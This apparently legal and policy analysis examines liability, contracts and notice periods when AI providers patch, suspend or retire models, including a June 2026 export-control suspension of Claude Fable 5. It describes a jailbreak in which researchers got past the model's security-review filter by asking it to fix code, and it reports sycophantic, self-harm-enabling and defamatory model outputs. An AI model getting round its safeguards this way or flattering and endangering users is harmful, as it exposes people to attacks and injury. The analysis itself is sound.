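A customer's contract with the provider doesn't limit these claims, because Article 15 forbids a maker from using a contract to exclude or cap its liability to the injured person. If a customer builds a wellbeing app on a defective model, an injured user can sue both the customer, as maker of the app, and the provider, as maker of a component. The customer and the provider may then dispute who bears the loss.

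Because of the starting date, two versions of one model may fall under different rules. A version released in January 2027 falls under the new directive, while one released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, where lawyers still dispute whether software counts as a product. Substantially modifying the older version probably brings it under the new rules too, which gives a provider a small reason to leave it unchanged.

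### What American lawsuits have argued

In the United States, people who say that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have relied mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability law. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that GPT-4o's design encouraged dependence, and that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversations. The second allegation would be damaging if proven, because it would show that the company's systems had already detected the self-harm content. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms and got around its safeguards.

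Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's safety tests to release it ahead of a Google product, despite internal warnings that the model was too flattering. The Raine family asked for a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically. If a judge granted that order, OpenAI would have to change the product without a notice period for users.

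Early rulings in other cases have differed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue her suit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

In the same month, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had kept the model in service even though it was known to make things up. The court found no negligence, noting OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and its repeated warnings to users. One reader saw the false statement and did not believe it. The decision suggests that a provider may leave a fault in place if it warns people and keeps working on a repair, at least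 when the fault is common to all such models and does little damage. A court would probably require more if the fault were physically hurting people and a repair were ready.

American law imposes no general duty to recall a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, recognises liability for failing to recall only if a government directive required the recall or the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A seller may, however, have to warn buyers about a danger it discovers after the sale. These rules developed for goods such as cars and ladders, which leave the seller's hands. An AI provider produces each answer on its own servers, so a plaintiff can argue that there is nothing to recall and that the provider supplied a dangerous answer after learning of the danger. That argument seems strong, but courts have had few chances to test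 it.

### Whether a repair counts as an admission

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces the risk that patching a model will be treated as an admission that it was defective. If a provider takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. They can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the provider denies it.

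The protection covers only repairs made after the injury. Suppose a provider adds a filter to its own service on March 10, but the filter reaches a partner's hosting cloud later. Someone injured on March 8 cannot use the filter as proof of a defect, but someone injured on March 12 through the still unfiltered hosting cloud can. A provider that repairs its own service before its partners' services therefore creates evidence for anyone injured in between.

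The rule excludes evidence of the repair itself, but many federal courts admit the investigation that led to it. A jury may therefore see a frank public account of what went wrong, such as the one OpenAI published about GPT-4o, even when the court excludes evidence of the rollback. Many courts also refuse to apply the rule when a government forced the repair, because the rule is meant to encourage voluntary repairs.

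The suits against OpenAI in California's state courts follow state rules of evidence. California has a provision similar to Rule 407, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one repair out of evidence. The same reasoning applies to a provider with hundreds of millions of users, because even without Rule 407, leaving a fault unrepaired will usually lead to more claims than repairing it would make easier to prove.

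The new European directive has no direct equivalent. European courts may consider a recall or similar safety measure when deciding whether a product was defective, but the preamble states that the measure does not by itself create a presumption of a defect.

### Limits on changing a service sold to businesses

Business customers who want to limit the provider's power usually rely on the duty of good faith, which American courts read into every contract. The duty prevents one side from using its discretion to deprive the other of what it bargained for, but it rarely overrides clear wording. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), California's supreme court refused to use good faith to forbid what a lease expressly allowed. A provider with an express right to update its service is therefore in a strong position, particularly if it acted against a real danger. Its position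 is weaker if the customer can show that the danger was a pretext, such as for moving customers to a more expensive model.

A customer may also argue that the provider's promise was illusory, meaning that the provider remained free not to perform. An illusory promise cannot support a binding contract. In 2009 a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in the terms of Blockbuster, a video rental company, because the company could change those terms whenever it liked. A provider that may remove any model at any time, while the customer owes a fixed minimum payment, seems open to the same objection.

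But the argument often doesn't help the customer. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a California appeals court considered a contract that let a record company choose whether to market Tom Waits's music. Because the other side had received a guaranteed payment, the contract was not illusory, and the court saw no reason to limit the company's choice. A provider that supplies some service and gives notice of some changes can make a similar argument. If the customer wins, the contract is usually unenforceable, which may release the customer from a minimum payment but will not bring back the model.

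Some European countries give businesses more protection against standard terms. German courts review them for fairness even between companies. In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from relying on its written standard terms to deliver something substantially different from what the other side reasonably expected, unless the term is reasonable. A clause that allowed urgent safety changes would probably pass that test, while one that allowed any change for any reason might not. But customers often cannot use these rules because their contracts choose American law. The British protection also does not apply if English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it.

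### Stronger rights for consumers

Consumers have clearer rights. Under the EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a contract term may be unfair if it lets a seller alter a product without a valid reason stated in the contract. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive (2019/770) allows a company to change a digital service during the contract only if the contract permits the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly.

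If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also explain it reasonably in advance. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract and the law. The company is unlikely to have that option if the old model has a known danger.

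Article 19 has no express exception for emergencies, but it covers only changes beyond what is needed to keep the service in conformity, meaning up to the standard the consumer may expect. Article 8 requires companies to supply updates for that purpose, including security updates. A filter that only stops a model from giving dangerous advice is arguably such an update, so a company can install it at once. If the filter also blocks a large share of harmless questions, it is harder to defend as a conformity update, and the company may owe its users notice and a chance to end the contract.

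Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), a version for European consumers that the company has since replaced, promised at least 30 days' notice, where feasible, of changes that would materially reduce the service. It made an exception for urgent situations such as preventing abuse, obeying the law or dealing with security problems. Subscribers who left after a material change would get back part of their fees. Those terms did not cover businesses using the API, and Anthropic's undated commercial terms contain nothing similar.

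The difference leaves many business customers with losses they may be unable to recover. A company that sells a language-learning app in Spain must give its subscribers the rights in Article 19, even if the model's provider made the change. If 2,000 subscribers leave because the app got worse, the company loses their fees. The directive lets a seller bring a claim against a supplier further up the chain for a service that fails or falls below standard, under conditions set by national law. It creates no such claim for a lawful change that subscribers merely dislike, so the company needs its contract with the provider to include one.

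### A fault found on Monday

Suppose a provider releases a model on January 4, 2027. On Monday, January 11, it learns that in long conversations the model tells people to double their dose of a common heart medicine. By Tuesday, it can have a filter ready to block all advice on doses. But it has promised business customers 60 days' notice of any change that reduces what the model can do, with no exception for safety. If it sent notice on Monday, the 60 days would end on March 12.

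No statute described above clearly requires the provider to install the filter on Tuesday. Wrong doses given to scattered individuals are not a catastrophic risk under California's law, and New York's is similarly narrow. Article 20 of the AI Act does not yet apply. The Commission could eventually ask for a correction, but it is unlikely to finish a dialogue with the provider before March. China's measures would matter only if the provider served the public there and the advice counted as illegal content.

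Liability gives the provider a much stronger reason to act. If a user in Germany takes a double dose on Thursday and is injured, the new Product Liability Directive lets that user sue without proving carelessness, although the provider could still argue that the advice was only information. An American user suing for negligence would have to prove more, but would have excellent evidence because the provider knew about the problem on Monday, had a filter on Tuesday and left it off. A jury might award punitive damages. The 60-day promise would be a poor defence because the injured person never agreed to it.

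A provider that has promised to keep a model unchanged still breaks that promise if it installs a filter to block dangerous answers. American courts excuse a party when an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes performance impracticable, but the provider would struggle to show this because everyone in the industry knows that models develop faults. A court is still unlikely to order the provider to remove the filter, because courts do not compel conduct that is against public policy. The customer would have to settle for damages. Standard contracts limit these to about a year's fees and usually exclude lost profits.

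The provider should therefore install the filter on Tuesday and notify customers the same day. By doing so, it risks limited claims from customers instead of unlimited claims from injured people. The promise still discourages the provider from doing more than the danger requires. If the provider withdrew the whole model when a filter on doses would have been enough, a customer that used the model only to read invoices could claim damages for a breach that the danger did not require.

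Courts are more willing to excuse a party that stops performing a contract to obey a government order. Customers might still object that the provider caused the order by selling a faulty model.

The law's requirements also depend on the date. Suppose the same case arose in January 2028, and the fault made the model reject qualified job applicants because of their age. By then, a customer that sells a hiring tool in the EU would have to correct or disable the tool immediately if the fault put it in breach of the Act. Sixty days of the unchanged model would be no use to that customer, and it would probably be the first to ask the provider to ignore the notice period.

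## When a government orders a model off: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government barred Anthropic from supplying it to foreigners, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. According to *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

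### From Amazon's warning to the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

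Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. But a person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard of a national security threat. A 90-minute deadline could have come after hours of calls, so both sides may be partly right. They still disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem first.

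Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

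The law firm Steptoe explains why nationality mattered. Once the government puts a product under export control, a company needs a federal licence to provide it to a foreigner abroad. Giving a foreigner access inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a German engineer in Seattle, just as it did for one in Munich. In principle, it could have kept serving foreigners by obtaining licences that covered them all.

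### Why everyone lost access

The order did not mention American users. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows only a user's approximate location.

The problem was worse with business customers. Suppose an American insurer has built Fable 5 into its claims software, and one of the 40 employees who use it is Canadian. Anthropic sees only requests from the insurer's software. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, points out that Anthropic would have had to collect citizenship details across its whole customer base and make sure that the companies hosting or reselling the model, and their customers, also obeyed the restriction.

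This explanation is convincing for the first night but less so for the third week. By then Anthropic might have served American companies that promised in writing to let only US citizens use the model, although it would have risked breaking the order if one of them was careless. Some selective access did work. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But the government had approved those particular organisations, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic could have checked nationality on its own.

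The order also divided users in a way that had little to do with the danger. Anyone could have used the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American criminal would have kept access while a British hospital lost it.

### Down the chain in one evening

Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute until the model stopped responding. Two outage trackers kept the notices that Anthropic and AWS posted that evening (IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026; Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026).

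| Eastern time, June 12 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | IsDown |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works in Claude's app and in Claude Code | Willison |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | Pingoru |
| 9:57 p.m. | Fable 5 answers its last greeting through the API | Willison |
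| 9:59 p.m. | The API returns an error | Willison |

Anthropic therefore took more than four and a half hours to cut off at least one API user. Customers watching the status page that Friday night had about an hour's warning.

Developers got an error message that Fable 5 was not available and that they should use Opus 4.8, but the error did not switch them automatically. The State of AI, a news site, reported that new requests went to a weaker model. That may have been true in some products, but Willison's request failed. A customer whose software had no substitute model ready would have had to change it by hand.

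Businesses that resold the model or had built it into their products had to withdraw it too, which affected many people who had no contract with Anthropic. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in every version of its programming assistant, Copilot, that day and apologised to its users. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, also lost the model, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026). AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* recorded that the model also went offline on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes developers' requests to many companies' models.

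The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, in a post copied by traeai (2026). On AWS, whether a customer had Fable 5 back that day depended partly on which address its software called. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, found on the afternoon of July 1 in Tokyo that requests routed within the United States worked. AWS now listed the model in five regions, up from two in June. But requests through a worldwide route failed, and so did requests through a second AWS interface called Mantle. Classmethod had not tested Mantle in June, so the suspension may not have caused that failure.

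### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

When Fable 5's filters blocked a request to review code for security issues, Amazon's researchers asked the model to fix the code instead, according to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, whose account Forrester relays. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so asking for a fix can reveal much of what a review would have. Moussouris said the process took several steps and manual work.

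In its first statement, Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and previously known. By June 30 it had tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

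This is a good answer to the charge that Amazon's examples had given attackers something new, but it does less to address the worry that the same technique might get more out of Fable 5 on harder code, where the model's advantage over its rivals would matter. Anthropic said the technique opened up only routine defensive work, but that was its own assessment. It did report some outside support for its safeguards in general, saying that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered them extraordinarily strong.

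The government appeared to be judging what the model could do if its filters failed, while Anthropic was judging what had actually got through them. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. A comparison with Haiku could therefore be accurate and still not persuade officials.

Semafor reported a more alarming reason for the order: the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would make the order much easier to defend. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

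Opinion outside the dispute did not split neatly by party. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticized Fable 5's hidden safeguard days earlier, called the order "simply cartoonish". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thought the controls on foreigners inside the United States were absurd. Security experts led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. That seems a serious drawback, because Amazon's report came from the kind of testing regulators should want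 to hear about.

*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, criticises Anthropic instead. It argues that a company cannot call its model uniquely dangerous and then say that a jailbreak of it provides nothing that other models don't. The firm grants that both claims may have some truth. They can be reconciled, because the first is about the model without its filters and the second is about a few answers that got past them. Still, a company that advertises a model's dangers gives officials a reason to assume the worst when a filter fails.

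Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

### How much work stopped

Most of the evidence suggests that few established businesses suffered badly. Forrester judged that many organisations had been testing Fable 5 but most had not yet meaningfully built it into products. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk* similarly found that few law firms were using it in live work, although Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had already let its customers opt in to early access.

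GitHub's settings support this view. Fable 5 was off by default on Copilot's business plans. To turn it on, an administrator had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Many companies take longer than three days to approve that.

Others described more damage, but only in general terms. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that code-review systems and customer-facing applications broke that day, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, a figure that probably includes everyone who could have selected it. None of them measured how much work was lost, and Forrester's estimate is more plausible because it fits how slowly large companies adopt a new model.

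Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, which limited the harm. It was a poorer substitute for Mythos 5, which users had chosen for security work that Anthropic says no other model does as well. Switching also takes some care. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to check their promises to customers, their rules on data and their validation procedures before rerouting work to another model. It also advised them to look for software that adopts the newest model automatically, since a company might be using Fable 5 without having chosen it.

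Outside the United States, the reaction was mostly about dependence. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Forrester recommended that companies test a second provider in advance. It advised against simply buying a European or Chinese model, because those are subject to their own governments and export controls.

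### Outage, force majeure or neither

The suspension affected customers' software as an outage would, and both Anthropic and AWS posted it on their status pages. IsDown listed the Anthropic incident as minor, while Pingoru listed the AWS incident as major. Customers want to call it an outage because providers may owe them service credits for outages.

Customers would probably not get any compensation. The rest of the service was running, so a formula that covers the whole platform might register little downtime. Willison received a 404 error, the standard code for something that does not exist, and a formula that counts only server failures would ignore it. Terms.Law, a website on contracts, adds that most service-level agreements exclude downtime caused by law or government order, so 19 days without the model cost the vendor nothing.

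A force majeure clause excuses a party to a contract when an event beyond its control stops it from performing. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the defence exists in the United States only if the contract provides for it, and its scope depends on the wording. In English law, a party without such a clause has to rely on frustration, which applies when an unforeseen event makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties had in mind. The law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025) stresses that hardship and inconvenience are not enough. Losing one model for nineteen days would be unlikely to frustrate a year-long contract that covers several, but it might frustrate a contract to use Fable 5 on a two-week project in June.

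For most of Anthropic's direct customers, the suspension probably did not count as an outage or as force majeure. Force majeure excuses a party for breaking a promise, and Anthropic had not promised to keep any particular model available or to keep serving customers when it reasonably believed the law forbade it. Mishcon de Reya says most agreements with AI providers contain broad rights to suspend service for regulatory compliance.

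It is harder to say whether a right to suspend a service that the law prohibits extends to customers the order did not name. For example, a firm in Ohio with 12 employees, all US citizens, might have used Fable 5 to check its own code. No law forbade Anthropic to serve such a firm. The general rule on force majeure favours the firm because, according to the legal directory Best Lawyers, the clause may not excuse a party from all performance if it can still perform in part.

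Anthropic would reply that it was not relying on force majeure, and that its terms require only a reasonable belief. On June 12 it could not tell the firm in Ohio from a customer in Shanghai using a false address, so it could reasonably believe that the order prohibited the service as it then ran. This argument is strong for the first few days. If the firm had sent proof of citizenship during the second week and offered to let nobody else use the model, the belief would have been harder to defend. Anthropic would probably still win, because its terms contain no duty to keep a suspension narrow and it could rely on its freedom to remove a model altogether. The same firm would have a better case under OpenAI's terms, which allow suspension when the law requires it, because OpenAI would have to show that it could obey the order only by cutting off everyone.

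An AWS customer could also object that AWS, by its own account, revoked access because Anthropic asked it to. *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence. Such a letter normally binds the company that receives it, so it is uncertain whether the law required anything of AWS. But AWS could hardly go on selling a model that Anthropic had withdrawn, and AWS's terms treat Claude as another company's product.

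Any business that had promised Fable 5 to its own clients was in the weakest position. If its force majeure clause covered only government orders against the business itself, an order against its supplier might not count. The business could also have kept operating with Opus 4.8, so a client could argue that the order made the product worse but did not prevent delivery.

### What subscribers got back

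Anthropic reportedly offered prorated refunds to Pro, Max and Team subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14, if they cancelled by June 20. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) attributed this to Forbes, and Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* described a similar offer. Tech Times reported that Anthropic refused refunds to some people because they had cancelled too quickly, and that others had to request one through customer support.

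Subscribers had also lost part of a launch offer. Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in paid plans until June 22, according to the Free Press Journal, but the order ended this after three days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for another week, capped at half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted that subscribers still got less than the original two weeks. Anthropic's terms for one promotional offer let it suspend or end the offer at any time. If the launch offer had similar terms, subscribers could not have insisted on the missing days.

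After complaints, Anthropic extended the offer to July 12, as Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported, and then to July 19. From July 20, it made Fable 5 a permanent part of its Max and Team Premium plans and gave Pro and Team Standard users a one-time $100 credit. Willison (2026) attributed the last change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so not all of this should be counted as compensation for the suspension.

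Businesses that paid for the API by usage had no subscription to refund. Their losses would have come from wasted staff time and missed deadlines. The offers to subscribers did not cover these losses, and standard contracts mostly exclude them.

Karl Kahn, a customer, filed an unrelated class action against Anthropic on June 14, two days after the shutdown. He alleges that the company overstated how much use its Max plans allow, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic faces class action lawsuit over Claude Max subscription pricing claims*.

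### If Anthropic had withdrawn the model itself

According to Sacks, Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the fault or withdrawing Fable 5 voluntarily. Customers would have lost the model just as suddenly if Anthropic had withdrawn it, but the company's legal position would have been different. It could not have argued that the law prohibited the service. Nor could it have relied on force majeure, because a company's own decision is not an event beyond its control, even if an official asked for it. Anthropic would have had to argue that the jailbreak was an attack on its services, or rely on how little it had promised customers.

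A provider that has promised, for example, a year's notice before discontinuing a model has a reason to refuse an official's request to turn it off and wait for a formal order, because an order gives it a better excuse for breaking the promise. If the danger is real, people remain exposed to it while the provider waits. A safety exception in the contract would remove that incentive.

If Anthropic had acted voluntarily, it could also have chosen a narrower measure, such as blocking code-repair requests for a weekend while leaving the model available for everything else. The order ruled this out because it restricted people by nationality, whatever they used the model for.

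A provider acting on its own could probably shut a model down about as quickly, since Anthropic would have used much the same controls and sent the same request to AWS. The 19-day suspension is a poor guide to how long a voluntary one would last, because Anthropic had to negotiate as well as train a new classifier. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement only after the company had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A provider that needed only its own approval might have restored the model much sooner. It might also have taken longer if it had believed the danger was serious, which Anthropic never did.

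Customers were lucky that the order came so soon after launch. Forrester warned that the next suspension may come later in a model's life. After a year, many more companies would have tested their products on the model and promised results to their clients, so an error message recommending Opus 4.8 would help them much less.

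## Whether a pinned version can keep an unsafe model in service

A provider can switch off a pinned version of a hosted model. Pinning fixes the weights, but the provider still controls the filters, routing and access, so it can also make the version safer without changing the weights. An unsafe pinned version stays in service only while the provider allows it, for instance because the provider has promised to give customers notice or because customers protest when it tries to remove the model.

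### What pinning leaves to the provider

Suppose a provider learns that users can get an older pinned version to explain how to make a poison. The provider can first add a safety classifier that blocks those exchanges. The customer keeps the same weights under the same name and loses only the blocked answers, including some harmless ones blocked by mistake. If the classifier misses too much, the provider can send risky requests to a safer model, though the customer then no longer gets the pinned version's answers to them. If that fails too, the provider can suspend or withdraw the version.

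Flattery is harder to fix from outside the model. A classifier can recognise a question about poison by its subject, but excessive praise for a bad business plan looks much like honest praise for a good one. OpenAI's first step in April 2025 was to edit the system prompt, but such an edit does not reach API customers. A provider that secretly added lines to those customers' prompts would face the same complaints as Anthropic did over Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The only thorough fix is usually new weights, which means a new version.

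Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Foundry service, promises that a model's weights stay fixed once it is generally available, and that security patches to the surrounding software do not affect its answers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "legacy" model as one that will receive no more updates, although the company currently lists no model in that state. A customer on an old version should therefore expect to get a repair by moving to a successor, not through an update under the same name.

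Providers do work on models already in use, but the examples so far involve fairly new ones. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters twice within two months of its release. It also added a watermark to Claude Sonnet 4.6 nine months after that model's release, but this was unrelated to any dangerous fault. It is less clear that a provider would build a new filter for a version that few customers still use and that it plans to retire in the spring.

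### How much notice customers get

The companies publish retirement schedules, which mostly concern ordinary ageing. A few also allow faster removal for safety.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. These minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". This is the clearest safety exception in any of the schedules, although OpenAI does not define a safety concern or set a shorter minimum notice period for when one arises.

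OpenAI has given less than the six months' notice even without listing a safety or compliance reason. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API three months later, on January 14, 2027. OpenAI may regard these models as a special case, but a customer who had planned around the published minimum lost half the notice it expected.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It gave about six months for Claude 3 Opus in 2025, but it has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025, so customers should expect about the minimum. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it mentions no safety exception to the notice period.

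Anthropic has removed a model quickly despite the missing exception. It lists Fable 5 as retiring no sooner than June 9, 2027, a year after release, yet customers lost access to the model for 19 days in June 2026. A retirement date is when a provider expects to end a model for good, and it does not guarantee that the model will be available every day until then.

Microsoft sets a version's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and reminds customers at least 60 days before that date. After 12 months, only customers who already use the version can create new deployments of it. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice if it finds compliance or security problems. It is doubtful whether flattery or bad medical advice would count as a security problem, for the same reason as in Google's contract.

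As of May 2026, Google announced a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and it blocked new users one month before retirement. Its schedule included no minimum notice period and no safety exception. The Gemini models it had retired or scheduled for retirement by then had lifespans of about 12 to 16 months. Google's general cloud terms contain the exception for material security risks, and in October 2024 Google Cloud added a suspension clause headed "Generative AI Safety and Abuse".

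Amazon's Bedrock service keeps models launched before September 7, 2026 available for at least 12 months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. For later models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. The only express exception is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's own schedule, including faster removal for safety. To remove any other Bedrock model early for safety reasons, AWS would have to rely on the emergency wording in its main contract.

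| | Notice before an ordinary retirement | Faster removal for safety | Use after the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 months for specialised models, about 2 weeks for previews | Yes | Sometimes, on dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Not mentioned | Not offered |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, reminder at least 60 days before | Yes, for security or compliance | No |
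| Google | No minimum stated | Not in the schedule | No |
| AWS, newer models | 6 months or 45 days | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol | By private arrangement with the model's provider |

As the last column shows, OpenAI and AWS both leave open the possibility that a customer may keep a model after everyone else has lost access. That customer will probably be large, and its copy will get less scrutiny because few other people will be using the model and reporting faults. Neither company states that it would refuse or end such an arrangement if the model proved unsafe. Microsoft avoids this problem by refusing all extensions.

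A model can also stay available on a hosting cloud after its maker's scheduled shutdown. Bedrock and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they manage, so Anthropic's dates do not apply there. Fine-tuned copies, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, can last even longer. OpenAI ends these copies together with the original model, but Microsoft lists October 1, 2027 as the last day for fine-tuned copies of a GPT-4o version from August 2024, more than eight months after OpenAI plans to shut down that version.

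Preview versions have little protection. Microsoft gives 30 days' notice and then moves customers to another version or ends the service, and Google Cloud excludes pre-release features from its deprecation policy. This is convenient for safety, since people know least about new models, but a business that builds on a preview accepts most of the risk of a sudden change.

A provider's systems may also fail to keep a model available until its published shutdown date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers reported that the model had begun to return errors before October 16, 2026, the date they had been given. One wrote that an application was completely offline. None of them knew whether Google had done this deliberately.

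### Whether older versions are less safe

Providers often justify retirements partly by calling the new models safer. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the word in the opening lines of their retirement notices, but neither gives a test result there. Whether the new models are safer depends on the kind of danger.

When a model is dangerous because of what it can do, an older version is usually safer. Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 to a weaker model relies on this. But in Anthropic's tests, older models matched Fable 5 on the examples from Amazon's report, so removing only the newest model would have achieved little on those tasks. On harder tasks, the newer model would probably have been more dangerous.

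A fault in a model's manner, such as flattery, can appear in either the newer or the older version. After the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, a customer who had kept the older weights was better off. A later model may flatter less because its maker learned from that mistake, in which case a customer who stays on the old version keeps the fault.

Old versions tend to become more vulnerable to jailbreaks over time. People have had longer to find ways past the safeguards of a model released 18 months ago and post them online, and because its weights are fixed, the provider cannot train it to resist them. Filters can compensate, but only if the provider keeps applying new ones to the old model. A customer can ask when the provider last updated the classifiers in front of a pinned version and whether it reruns its jailbreak tests on versions it has scheduled for retirement.

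A customer could also test both versions itself, by sending the same prompts to each and having people grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. This works well for common faults such as flattery. It works badly for rare ones. If a version gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of finding even one:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095

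The customer would need to grade about 30,000 answers and find none dangerous to be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below one in 10,000. Few customers can test on that scale, but a provider that monitors millions of real requests can. The provider will therefore usually learn of a rare danger first, and the customer will have to trust the provider's report.

Retiring models makes these comparisons harder. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for continuing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again eventually. That would help researchers, but it would also expose users to the models' old faults unless Anthropic added current filters.

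### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users keeping an old model in service against the provider's plans. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI restored the model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

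The version that returned was different from the one OpenAI had rolled back in April, but GPT-4o was still the model the Raine family sued OpenAI over that same August.

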